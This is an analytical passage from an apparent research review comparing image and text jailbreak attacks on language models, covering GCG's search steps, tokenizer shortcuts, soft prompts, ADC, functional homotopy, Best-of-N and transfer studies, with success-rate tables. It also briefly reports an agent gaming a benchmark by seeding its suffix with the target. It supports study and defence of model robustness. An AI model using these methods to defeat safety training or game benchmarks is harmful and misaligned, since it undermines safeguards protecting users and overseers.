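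A gap in safety training may make an attacker's job easier when the aim is a harmful answer. But it can't explain how an image makes a model produce an output that has nothing to do with refusal, such as the fixed sentence in Bailey and colleagues' specific-string task, because safety training doesn't teach a model to avoid harmless sentences.

It is unclear whether safety training on images protects models against optimised images. Ding and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this protection often generalised weakly to adversarial attacks. The newer measurements mostly concern other inputs. Zhang and colleagues did not test adversarial images, so the fall to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies only to harmful requests with a blank image.

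Training on ordinary harmful images may not be enough. A white-box attacker would start from a higher loss but could still compute the gradient and follow it down. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on randomly altered images, its error rate on adversarial images barely fell, whereas training on adversarial images lowered it a great deal. A vision-language model may behave differently, but some of the recent work that Zhang and colleagues survey includes adversarial attacks in the safety training.

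## What happens when continuity or gradient access is removed

Researchers can test the common explanation, that images are easier to attack because they are continuous, by changing one part of the set-up. If it is right, image attacks should lose their advantage on a model that turns images into discrete tokens. A text-only model should be as easy to attack as one that accepts images once the attacker can feed it continuous vectors. An attacker who can't compute gradients should gain little from adjusting pixels, because only the gradient shows which way to change each one.

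### A model that reads images as tokens

Chameleon is an open family of models from Meta that represents text and images alike as discrete tokens. Its developers trained it from scratch on both, instead of attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. An image tokenizer first encodes an image as 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each. It then replaces each vector $z$ with the nearest entry in a fixed list $C$:

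$$q(z) = \arg\min_{c \in C} \lVert z - c \rVert$$

A small change to the pixels moves $z$ slightly but usually doesn't change which entry is nearest. The output of $q$ then stays the same, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no useful gradient. Text attackers face the same rounding problem.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got round it with what they call a tokenizer shortcut. They trained a small two-layer network to imitate the replacement step with a smooth function, then computed gradients through the imitation. They built two versions:

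- The embedding shortcut turns each $z$ directly into a vector in the language model's embedding space, pointing as nearly as possible in the same direction as the embedding of the token that the real tokenizer would choose.
- The one-hot shortcut gives every token a probability and passes on the weighted average of the token embeddings.

For the one-hot shortcut, let $s_j$ be the network's score for token $j$ and $e_j$ the token's embedding. The language model then receives

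$$h = \sum_j p_j e_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the network spreads the probability across tokens. At $T = 1$, the trained network was almost certain of one token each time, and the gradients for all the others vanished. If two tokens' scores differ by 12, raising $T$ from 1 to 6 increases the weaker token's probability from about 0.000006 to 0.12 and makes that probability about 2,800 times as sensitive to small changes in the scores. At higher temperatures, however, $h$ becomes a blend of tokens, which no image can put into the unmodified model.

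Rando and colleagues optimised a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests to make the model more likely to open its answer agreeably, with no limit on how far the pixels could change. Two judge models classified the answers. The two shortcuts succeeded on 18.8% and 13.8% of requests when the target opening was "Sure" alone, and on 70.0% and 71.3% when it also restated the request. For comparison, the team ran GCG with 20 text tokens.

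| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Success with the shortcut (%) | Success with the real tokenizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 2.5 |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| Text (GCG, 20 tokens) | – | 63.8 |

With the shortcut in place, image attacks succeed on five or six more of the 80 requests than text attacks, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The shortcut also effectively turns Chameleon into an adapter model, in which a two-layer network feeds continuous vectors to the language model, as in LLaVA-1.5. An attacker can use the shortcut only on their own copy of the model, where more direct attacks are also possible. In one such attack, Rando and colleagues used 20 example requests to find a direction in the activations associated with refusal, then subtracted it. This succeeded on 81.3% of the test requests, more than with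 any image.

With the real tokenizer restored, every image from the embedding shortcut failed. Those images had presumably relied on vectors that match no token, which the tokenizer rounded to vectors that do. Images from the one-hot shortcut still worked on 38 of the 80 requests, compared with 51 for GCG.

Text attacks therefore do better on the discrete path, but the comparison is unfair to images in one respect. The attackers computed the loss through the shortcut throughout the search and kept the image with the lowest loss, so they never selected for success with the real tokenizer. GCG tests its shortlist on real tokens, and an image attacker could similarly pass candidate images through the real tokenizer and keep the best. The 47.5% is therefore a lower limit on what images can achieve here.

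In other respects the comparison favours images. An image fills 1,024 positions in Chameleon's input, about 51 times as many as the adversarial text. Rando and colleagues tried several temperatures for the one-hot shortcut but report only one configuration of GCG.

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the shortcut (%) | 12.9 | 25.6 | 34.7 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.6 |
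| Success with the real tokenizer (%) | 0.0 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

With the real tokenizer, the image attack succeeded on 47.5% of requests at a temperature of 6 but only 7.8% at a temperature of 8. The shortcut imitates the tokenizer most closely at a temperature of 1, yet none of the attacks that succeeded at that setting still worked with the real tokenizer. Because the method is so erratic, its results are weak evidence of how well the best possible attack on discrete images would work. Still, approximate gradients jailbroke the model on almost half the requests even though it reads images only as tokens, so discrete images are harder to attack but not safe.

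The 72.5% figure in the abstract comes from a different test, in which Rando and colleagues optimised one image on ten or 20 requests and tried it on the 80 others. GCG, the text attack, reached 50.0% at best. The image's lead probably depends on the embedding shortcut used to make it, because in the main experiment every image made with that shortcut failed on the real tokenizer. With the one-hot shortcut, the best image reached 53.8%, hardly more than GCG.

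One further result bears on the idea that images get around safety training because developers did the training with text. Rando and colleagues applied Circuit Breakers, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful content. This training used only text, yet it reduced the success of images to 0.0% and 3.8%, compared with 10.0% for GCG. Text-based protection can evidently carry over to images, at least in a model that has handled both as tokens from the start. (It was crude protection, because models trained this way often produced gibberish.)

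### Checking the saving in computation

Rando and colleagues also write that the image attack needs a third of GCG's computation. Successful attacks of both kinds took around 100 steps. In each step, the image attack makes one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 tokens, while GCG makes 512 forward passes and one backward pass over 20 tokens. Counting a backward pass as three forward passes, as the team does, the ratio of GCG's cost to the image attack's is

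$$\frac{20 \times (512 + 3)}{1{,}024 \times (1 + 3)} = \frac{10{,}300}{4{,}096} \approx 2.5$$

The published totals are 1,060,000 and 400,000, a ratio of 2.65, which the paper rounds up to three. The total for GCG includes 20,000 backward operations on tokens, but 20 tokens over 100 steps make only 2,000. This error hardly changes the result, because forward passes account for nearly all of GCG's computation.

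A bigger uncertainty is that the count covers only the adversarial tokens. Each pass also processes the harmful request and the target opening, and GCG makes far more passes. If those came to 40 tokens, GCG would need about seven times as much computation as the image attack. GCG could avoid some of this by storing the computation for text that comes before the adversarial tokens, and the image attack also has to encode the image, so the true ratio depends on the software.

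The overall ratio also understates how much less compute the continuous search needs per token. Per adversarial token and step, the image attack takes 4 units of compute and GCG takes 515, about 129 times as much. GCG's total is within a factor of three of the image attack's only because GCG searches over far fewer tokens.

### Continuity without an image

Soft prompts allow the reverse test because they make a text-only model's input continuous without an image, an encoder or visual training. The comparison by Qi and colleagues lacked this condition, but the soft-prompt experiments use other models and tasks.

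Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an RLHF-trained model. They ran PGD on all the embedding vectors at once, without projection, since they set no limit on how far the vectors could move. The model began its response with the target text for every request in the test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign also worked but took about ten times as many steps.

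A model can open agreeably without going on to give a harmful answer, and in some cases it just repeated the same phrase. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) evaluated whole answers in a larger experiment on four models, using one, five or 20 adversarial vectors. They counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The table gives two measures. For the stricter one, they judged only the answer at the first step where the model gave the target opening. For the looser one, they checked the model's answer every ten steps over 200 steps and counted the request as a success if any answer succeeded.

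| Model (success rates in %) | First agreeing answer, 1 vector | First agreeing answer, 20 vectors | Any answer, 1 vector | Any answer, 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53.8 | 68.5 | 89.4 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 93.7 | 93.3 | 99.4 | 97.9 |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 94.6 | 95.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.1 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.4 |

The Llama-2 row is the most informative because Mistral-7B here is a base model that its developers had not trained to refuse, and LlamaGuard is a classifier for screening messages rather than a chatbot.

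For comparison, Schwinn and colleagues quote GCG's published success rates of 56.0% on Llama-2 and 99.0% on Vicuna. On the stricter measure, the success rate of a soft prompt of 20 vectors is 12.5 points higher than GCG's on Llama-2 and almost six points lower on Vicuna. On the looser measure, soft prompts do clearly better than GCG on Llama-2, but this is partly because the attacker can choose from up to 20 answers. An answer without a refusal phrase is also not necessarily harmful. A toxicity classifier rated Llama-2's answers as significantly more toxic under attack but found no significant difference for Vicuna.

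Continuous and discrete attacks differ much more in compute than in success. *Soft Prompt Threats* reports that its attack needs nine steps on average to produce an agreeable opening, and calls this four orders of magnitude faster than comparable discrete attacks. If a backward pass again counts as three forward passes, nine steps take the equivalent of 36 forward passes. A GCG run of 100 steps with 512 candidates takes 51,500, or about 1,400 times as many, and a run of 500 steps takes about 7,200 times as many. The paper's claim is therefore roughly right for a long GCG run but overstated for a short one.

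But nine steps often don't produce a full jailbreak. Even with 20 vectors, almost a third of Llama-2's first agreeing answers still contained a refusal phrase. An attacker who used all 200 steps would need 800 units of compute, plus the compute to generate the answers to check. A GCG run of 100 steps would still need about 64 times as much. These estimates assume both attacks process the same amount of text, and GCG needs different numbers of steps on different models, but these differences are too small to close the gap.

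A soft prompt can work even when it is much smaller than an image. One embedding in Llama-2-7B holds 4,096 numbers, compared with 150,528 in MiniGPT-4's input image. Schwinn and colleagues optimised a single vector on a quarter of the requests, and the vector from the final step succeeded on 89.7% of the rest. With 20 vectors, the success rate was only 66.9%, probably because the larger prompt fitted the training requests too closely, as Bailey and colleagues' unconstrained image did. Four thousand numbers is still a lot, and the attacker could make each number as large as they liked, but an easy attack clearly doesn't require an image's extra dimensions.

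These results are hard to reconcile with the view that image attacks are easier mainly because of gaps in visual safety training. Llama-2-Chat was built to take only text and had safety training on text, yet continuous vectors overcame that training within a few steps.

These results show less clearly whether continuity or freedom from the vocabulary makes the attack easier. A soft prompt lets the attacker take small steps and use vectors that match no token, and Chameleon's real tokenizer removes both abilities at once. The attack may need so little compute because the search is smooth, because harmful vectors are common outside the vocabulary, or both.

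Soft prompts can also produce text attacks indirectly. In the published version of the paper, Schwinn and colleagues report that a model compromised by a soft prompt can be used to write jailbreaks in ordinary language, which makes continuous attacks useful against models that accept only text. But the compromised model writes new prompts instead of translating the vectors, so this doesn't settle whether each successful soft prompt has an equivalent in text.

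### Image attacks that work on only one model

An attacker without a model's weights can develop an attack on another model and hope it transfers. The GCG paper reported that text optimised on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although other researchers have since questioned how well such text transfers.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same effect with images. They tested more than 40 open adapter models, including 18 they built themselves, with various image encoders, language models and training data. They optimised each image to make a model give harmful answers to many requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

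Every image worked on the model it was made for, within 500 gradient steps. It took about as long whether or not the language model had gone through safety training, which is more evidence that ordinary safety training does little to slow a white-box image attack. But none of the images optimised on a single model worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model.

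Attacking several models at once is a common way to improve transfer to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images against groups of eight models by adding up the losses. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but failed on every model outside the group.

The next tests used increasingly similar models. Four models started from the same encoder, language model and random adapter weights, and differed only in how much extra training data they had received. An image made for one raised the scores of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data gave a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% for an ordinary image.

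An apparently minor difference in training blocked transfer altogether. Some developers train the adapter and the language model together from the start, while others, including LLaVA's, train the adapter alone first. An image made for a model trained the first way had no effect on an otherwise identical model trained the second way. Even an image made for eight close relatives of the second model failed against it, although the same approach brought scores close to the maximum for the other targets in the experiment.

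Attacking eight models at once proved no harder than attacking one, which suggests a reason why the attacks failed to transfer. An image has so many adjustable values that the attacker can find a separate weakness in each model and exploit all of them with one picture. Nothing in the search favours weaknesses that the models share. A text of twenty tokens has far fewer values to adjust, so one that works on one model may be more likely to exploit a weakness common to many. If so, the number of adjustable values makes image attacks easy to optimise but also makes them transfer badly. This is only a hypothesis, since Schaeffer and colleagues did not vary the number of pixels or run a text attack on their models.

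Rando and colleagues compared image and text attacks on the same targets. They optimised images and GCG text on Chameleon-7B, using 1, 10 or 20 requests, then tried both attacks on two other models.

| Attack made on Chameleon-7B (success rates in %) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Images, all versions | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GCG text, 1 request | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| GCG text, 10 requests | 6.3 | 41.3 |
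| GCG text, 20 requests | 5.0 | 7.5 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the best text attack raised the success rate by 32.5 points, while the images raised it by about one. The text results were uneven, though, and the text attack optimised on the most requests did slightly worse than no attack. The images were also at a disadvantage because Rando and colleagues made them with an embedding shortcut that neither target normally uses. Images made this way fail on Chameleon-7B itself once its real tokenizer is restored, so their failure on the 30-billion-parameter version is weak evidence about transfer if that model was running its own tokenizer.

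Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible, only that serious attempts to find them largely failed. They did achieve transfer using close relatives of the target model, but they have no precise definition of how similar two models must be. In 2025, Lin and colleagues held that images are still the easier way to manipulate open models. The two findings are compatible, because image attacks can be easier when the attacker has the model's weights and still transfer poorly to models whose weights the attacker lacks.

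### Attacks that use no gradients

If attacks from other models don't transfer, an attacker can only send inputs to the target and see its outputs. High dimension then makes the attack harder. In the linear example earlier, changing every pixel in the right direction was about 388 times as effective as changing each in a random direction. An attacker could find the right directions by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the effect on the loss, but that would take about 150,000 queries for a single step, and many services don't reveal the probabilities needed to compute a loss. Other methods can estimate the directions with fewer queries, but they all take more computation than a backward pass.

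*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that doesn't optimize a loss, so it needs no gradient. The attacker makes random variations of a harmful request, sends them one after another, and stops when the model gives a harmful answer. For text, the variations scramble letters and change capitals. For images, the attacker writes the request in a picture and varies features such as the font, colour and position. The procedure is otherwise the same, so it allows text and image attacks to be compared without gradients.

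The variations that work seem to have nothing in common. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports no significant relationship between the successful variations and the content of the request, and no difference between successful and failed variations when models compared them. An attacker therefore can't learn much from failures and mostly has to keep trying new variations.

Suppose a random variation of request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and each attempt is independent. The success rate after $N$ attempts, averaged over $K$ requests, is

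$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (1 - p_i)^N$$

Any comparison of text and image attacks depends on $N$, the number of attempts per request. On a hypothetical model, each image attempt might succeed 2% of the time for half the requests and never for the other half, while each text attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time for every request. If attempts are independent, image attacks would succeed on more requests at $N = 1$ (1% versus 0.2%), but text attacks would at $N = 1{,}000$ (about 86% versus 50%).

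| Attempts per request | Pictures (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 18.1 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 86.5 |

Image attacks would appear far more dangerous than text attacks in a study that stopped at 100 attempts, but text attacks would appear far more dangerous if the study continued to 1,000. Both results would be correct, because the better choice would depend on how many attempts an attacker could make.

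Extrapolating from a small number of attempts is risky for the same reason. The original work found that the success rate seems to follow a power law in $N$, which would let researchers predict the effect of thousands of attempts from a few hundred. Averaging over requests can produce such a law even though the failure rate for each request falls exponentially. If the $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, the average failure rate falls in proportion to $N^{-a}$ for large $N$, where $a$ depends on how many requests have a $p_i$ close to zero.

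*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real success rates follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the power law changes to exponential growth when $N$ is large, and the paper attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. The formula above shows how this can happen. After enough attempts on a finite set, the request with the smallest nonzero $p_i$ accounts for nearly all the failures that more attempts can still remove. Those failures then shrink exponentially, like $(1-p_i)^N$. A text curve and an image curve measured on a few dozen requests could differ at large $N$ merely because of which request was hardest in each format.

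Best-of-N doesn't directly test the common explanation, because its images contain written words and the attacker never makes small, guided changes to the pixels. A higher success rate for images would suggest that safety training is weaker for requests in images. A higher rate for text would be consistent with the white-box results, where much of the advantage of images comes from the gradient.

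The typographic attacks in the previous section need no search, so they show that images can keep an advantage without gradients. That advantage depends on how developers train a model to handle words in pictures. It can therefore differ between models, and training could remove it even though pixels would still be continuous.

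## How far better text optimisation has narrowed the gap

GCG, published in July 2023, was an early test of Carlini and colleagues' conjecture that a better search would find harmful text. Researchers have since published dozens of successors, and AI agents have begun designing them too. Several of the best use ideas from continuous optimisation.

### How GCG searches

GCG adds a suffix of adversarial tokens to the user's request and tries to make the model open its answer by agreeing to that request. With the settings in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the suffix has 20 tokens and each step goes as follows:

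1. One forward and one backward pass give a rough estimate of the effect of every possible substitution. The attacker shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 substitutions in all.
2. The attacker draws 512 of these substitutions at random.
3. The attacker runs the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes to get its exact loss.
4. The altered suffix with the lowest loss replaces the old one.

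A full attack repeats this 500 times, so the exact tests take 256,000 forward passes. The attacker keeps the best of the 512 substitutions without comparing it with the old suffix, so the loss rises if all of them are worse. This can help the search escape a local minimum.

GCG differs in one small way from AutoPrompt, the text attack in the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues. AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tests substitutions only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions. If only one of 20 positions can be improved, and ten of its 256 shortlisted tokens would improve it, AutoPrompt picks that position in one step out of 20. GCG has about a 63% chance of trying at least one of the ten tokens in each step.

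### What GCG did to the conjecture

The GCG paper compares four attacks on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. GBDA searches over probabilities, and PEZ optimises continuous embeddings that it rounds to the nearest tokens. In the exact-string test, an attack succeeded if the model output a given harmful sentence word for word. In the other tests, it succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. The last column gives results for a single suffix, optimised on 25 requests and then tried on 100 new ones.

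| Model | Attack | Exact string: success (%) | Exact string: loss | Separate suffix per request (%) | Shared suffix, new requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GBDA | 0 | 2.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna | PEZ | 0 | 2.3 | 11 | 3 |
| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25 | 0.5 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88 | 0.1 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-2 | GBDA | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2 | PEZ | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2 | AutoPrompt | 3 | 0.9 | 45 | 35 |
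| Llama-2 | GCG | 57 | 0.3 | 56 | 84 |

(The paper's text gives 55% instead of 57% for GCG's exact strings on Llama-2.) AutoPrompt and GCG made the same number of exact tests, so GCG's lead comes from how it chose what to test.

The conjecture was right for these two models, since text alone made both produce harmful output. The last two columns also show that the search still missed working suffixes. One suffix worked on 84 of 100 new requests to Llama-2, so a working 20-token suffix exists for each of those 84. Finding a separate suffix for each request should be easier than finding one that works for many, yet GCG succeeded for only 56 of 100 requests from the same collection.

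Better search accounts for only part of the progress, and an easier target probably explains a good part of the jump in 2023. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna, while ARCA had succeeded in at most 8% of Carlini and colleagues' cases. ARCA had to force the model to produce a toxic phrase, whereas AutoPrompt only had to get an agreeable opening, after which the model usually continued by itself. When AutoPrompt had to make the model produce an exact string instead, it succeeded a quarter of the time on Vicuna and almost never on Llama-2.

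### From blends of tokens to single tokens

GBDA and PEZ both search a continuous space, and both did far worse than GCG because their solutions become less effective when rounded to text. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by moving the continuous solution gradually closer to text during the search, so that little rounding is needed at the end.

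Their attack, ADC, gives each of the 20 positions a list of weights, one for every token in the vocabulary. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and the model receives the weighted blend of token embeddings. After each gradient step, the attacker keeps only the $S$ largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales what remains. The number kept depends on how well the attack is going:

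$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model gets wrong})$$

If the model gets 11 target tokens wrong, $S$ is about 60,000. Llama-2's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, so each position may blend any number of them. With three wrong, each position may blend about 20 tokens. With one wrong, $S$ is 2.7, so some positions keep two tokens and others three. Once the model gets the whole target right, each position holds a single token, so the blend is now real text.

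The attack works best with gradual tightening. With the adaptive rule, it succeeded on 96.2% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 62.3% when Hu and colleagues fixed $S$ at 2 throughout and none when they fixed it at 3. The attack also depends on momentum, which adds up gradients from earlier steps. Without it, the rate fell to 4.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gradient at any single point gives little information once most weights are zero.

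ADC also avoids the vanishing gradients that Rando and colleagues encountered on Chameleon. Vanishing gradients affect GBDA too, where a token whose weight falls close to zero can hardly recover. ADC changes the weights directly instead of the scores underlying them, so a token it has dropped can come back.

A second version, ADC+, uses half as many random starting points. If it has found no successful attack after 5,000 steps, it switches to GCG for 100 more, starting from its best text so far.

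| Model | Attack | Maximum computation | Harmful requests (%) | Minutes per request | Exact strings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 1 | 53.8 | 20.6 | 41.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ADC | 0.93 | 96.2 | 11.1 | 32.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ADC+ | 0.67 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 75.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 1 | 99.4 | 3.0 | 90.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | ADC | 0.93 | 99.8 | 2.3 | 99.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | ADC+ | 0.67 | 99.8 | 1.6 | 100.0 |
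| Zephyr-7B | GCG | 1 | 98.1 | 13.2 | 52.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | ADC | 0.93 | 99.8 | 7.9 | 92.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | ADC+ | 0.67 | 98.8 | 6.1 | 98.4 |

(The paper puts GCG's maximum at 2.57 million forward passes, but 500 steps make only 257,000, and that is the number its ratios fit.)

Success on Llama-2 nearly doubled, but computation fell only modestly. ADC+ can still use two thirds as much as GCG, and it takes a bit under half the time on average because it more often finishes early. A soft prompt, which never has to become text, needs only about a thousandth of GCG's computation to make the model start its reply by agreeing. Most of the computation needed to attack through text evidently remains even when much of the search is continuous.

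ADC alone did worse than GCG in only one case, the exact strings on Llama-2. Its progress slowed once the loss was low, and GCG was better at making the last few changes. Hu and colleagues attribute this to their large, fixed step size, so better tuning may fix it.

*Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) combines the two kinds of search at every step. The method adjusts probabilities for the tokens, but accepts a change only if a real prompt sampled from them has a lower loss than the recent candidates. Some of the tests were on classification, where the aim is to find a prompt that makes a model label texts correctly. The method beat GCG on five of six datasets with GPT-2 Large, mostly by narrow margins, and on three of six with OPT-350M. Without the acceptance rule, accuracy with OPT-350M fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on one set of film reviews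 but rose by 2.5 points on another.

### Attacking a weakened model first

Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, found something else to vary continuously. A text attacker can't change tokens by small amounts, but an attacker who has the weights can change the *model* by small amounts. Write $F(p, x)$ for the loss when a model with weights $p$ reads the suffix $x$. The usual attack holds $p$ fixed and searches over $x$. Functional homotopy starts with $p$:

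1. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and saves copies along the way. This gives a chain $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_t$ from the original model to one that hardly refuses at all.
2. The attacker finds a suffix that works on the weakest model, $p_t$, which is easy.
3. That suffix becomes the starting point for an attack on a slightly stronger model in the chain, and so on back to $p_0$.

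Neighbouring models in the chain differ little, so a suffix that works on one should need only a few changes to work on the next. The final suffix works on the original model without the weakened copies. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one chain for all their test requests and skipped many of the models in it.

At each stage they tried random token substitutions and kept the best, without using gradients to choose tokens. The table compares this method with GCG and with the same random search on the original model alone, over 200 requests.

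| Attack (success rates in %) | Llama-2, 500 iterations | Llama-2, 1,000 iterations | Llama-3, 500 iterations | Llama-3, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitutions | 28.0 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 47.0 |
| GCG | 53.5 | 63.5 | 44.5 | 59.0 |
| Functional homotopy | 86.5 | 99.5 | 46.0 | 76.5 |

On Llama-2, functional homotopy found a working suffix for 199 of the 200 requests, while GCG found one for 127. Working suffixes therefore existed for at least 72 of the 73 requests on which GCG failed, but its search missed them.

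An iteration of GCG takes 85% longer than one with random substitutions because it needs a gradient. Functional homotopy reached a success rate of 86.5% on Llama-2 in 500 iterations, which therefore took about as long as 270 iterations of GCG. GCG reached only 63.5% after 1,000 iterations, so functional homotopy got a better result in roughly a quarter of the time, excluding fine-tuning. An attacker with many requests can spread the fine-tuning time over all of them.

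Wang and colleagues also measured how well token gradients predict the effect of swapping in each token. For 20 requests and four positions in each suffix, they tried every token in the vocabulary, ranked the tokens by exact loss, and compared that ranking with the gradient's. They scored the agreement from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of the lists. A random ranking scored 0.50, and the gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on four models. For image models, they cite scores that typically exceed 0.90.

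This is some of the most direct evidence that continuity makes image attacks easier, because it compares the same kind of approximation on both inputs. The approximation works on images, where steps are short, and almost fails on tokens. But even a weak signal can help over many steps. On Llama-2, GCG reached 53.5% after 500 iterations, while random substitutions reached 37.5% in slightly more time. On Llama-3, however, the two were about level for the same time, at 44.5% and 47.0%.

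### Optimising an image and converting it to text

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, assumed that images are easier to attack and tried to use this against a text-only model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used a version of MiniGPT-4 that feeds images to this model with its weights unchanged, and ran PGD on an image until the model agreed to harmful requests. For each vector that encoded the resulting image, they looked up several of the nearest tokens. They then picked one of these tokens at random for each position to form a text suffix, and could repeat this to produce as many suffixes as they liked.

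For each of nine classes of harmful request, they optimised on 15 requests and tested on the rest. The method took 0.37 hours per class, about a thirtieth of GCG's 11.2 hours. Averaged over the classes, it succeeded on 85.0% of new requests from the same class, compared with 75.2% for GCG. On requests from the other classes, GCG was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 79.0%.

If this holds up, it removes much of the extra difficulty of attacking through text. It is also surprising, because rounding optimised vectors to tokens usually destroys the attack. In the same experiments, PEZ failed on every class, and soft prompts rounded to text had an average success rate of about a third. Niu and colleagues argue that the image encoder, which was trained to match images with text, keeps the vectors close to real tokens. They report an average cosine similarity of 5.02 between the vectors and their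 nearest tokens, compared with 0.47 for soft prompts. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the 5.02 result must involve a mistake and can't support their argument.

The comparison also favours the text converted from images, because an attacker who can draw many suffixes from a pool has more chances than one who gets a single suffix from GCG. Niu and colleagues say that combining several suffixes raised their success rate considerably. The converted text did better than the images it came from, which succeeded on 80.1% of new requests. Pooling probably explains this, since rounding seems unlikely to improve an attack. Converting an unoptimised image and drawing the same number of suffixes would have been a useful control.

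Even if the result is correct as reported, it only partly contradicts the common explanation. The final attack is text, but the attacker found it by searching over an image because that was faster.

### Algorithms designed by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) contains the largest recent comparison of text optimisers. The researchers gave AI agents the code and results of more than 30 existing attacks and a script for testing new ones on a fixed budget. An agent read the results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and tried again, typically about 100 times. The agents wrote only the programs that search for adversarial text, not the text itself. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

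The main benchmark removes everything specific to jailbreaking. The target is a sequence of ten random tokens, the attacker controls 15 tokens, and the model receives no other input. The compute limit is $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. By the paper's formula, that is enough for nearly 300,000 forward passes on a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 550 steps of standard GCG.

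The table gives the average loss on targets the agents had not seen. "Tuned" means that an automatic procedure adjusted the method's settings over 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
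| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Claude's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

These must be averages per target token, because blind guessing among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4 for each one. On that reading, the typical probability of each correct token rises from about one in 10,000 with AutoPrompt to one in 84 with GCG and one in six with Claude's best algorithm. (I-GCG is one of GCG's successors from 2024.)

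Claude built version 82 by combining ADC with a rescaling of the gradient inside the model and a change to how the loss is summed over parallel searches, then tuning the settings over dozens of versions. Kimi K2.6, another AI model, arrived at the same basic idea in a separate run and did about as well on Qwen. The researchers found little in these algorithms that was fundamentally new. The strongest text optimiser in this comparison is a continuous search that gradually turns its candidates into text, with settings that people had not tried.

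The benchmark also has a known solution, like the brute-force cases of Carlini and colleagues. Since the attacker controls more tokens than the target contains, it can in principle ask the model to repeat the target. One agent, GPT-5.5, started the search from a suffix that already contained the target, which cut the average loss on Qwen to 0.04. The researchers excluded this trick because it isn't a better search method, but it shows that nearly perfect solutions exist. GCG, which didn't start with the target in its suffix, ended at 7.62 on the same model. Nearly three years after GCG, text attacks were still limited mainly by search, at least on this task, and Claude's algorithm largely overcame that limit on Qwen.

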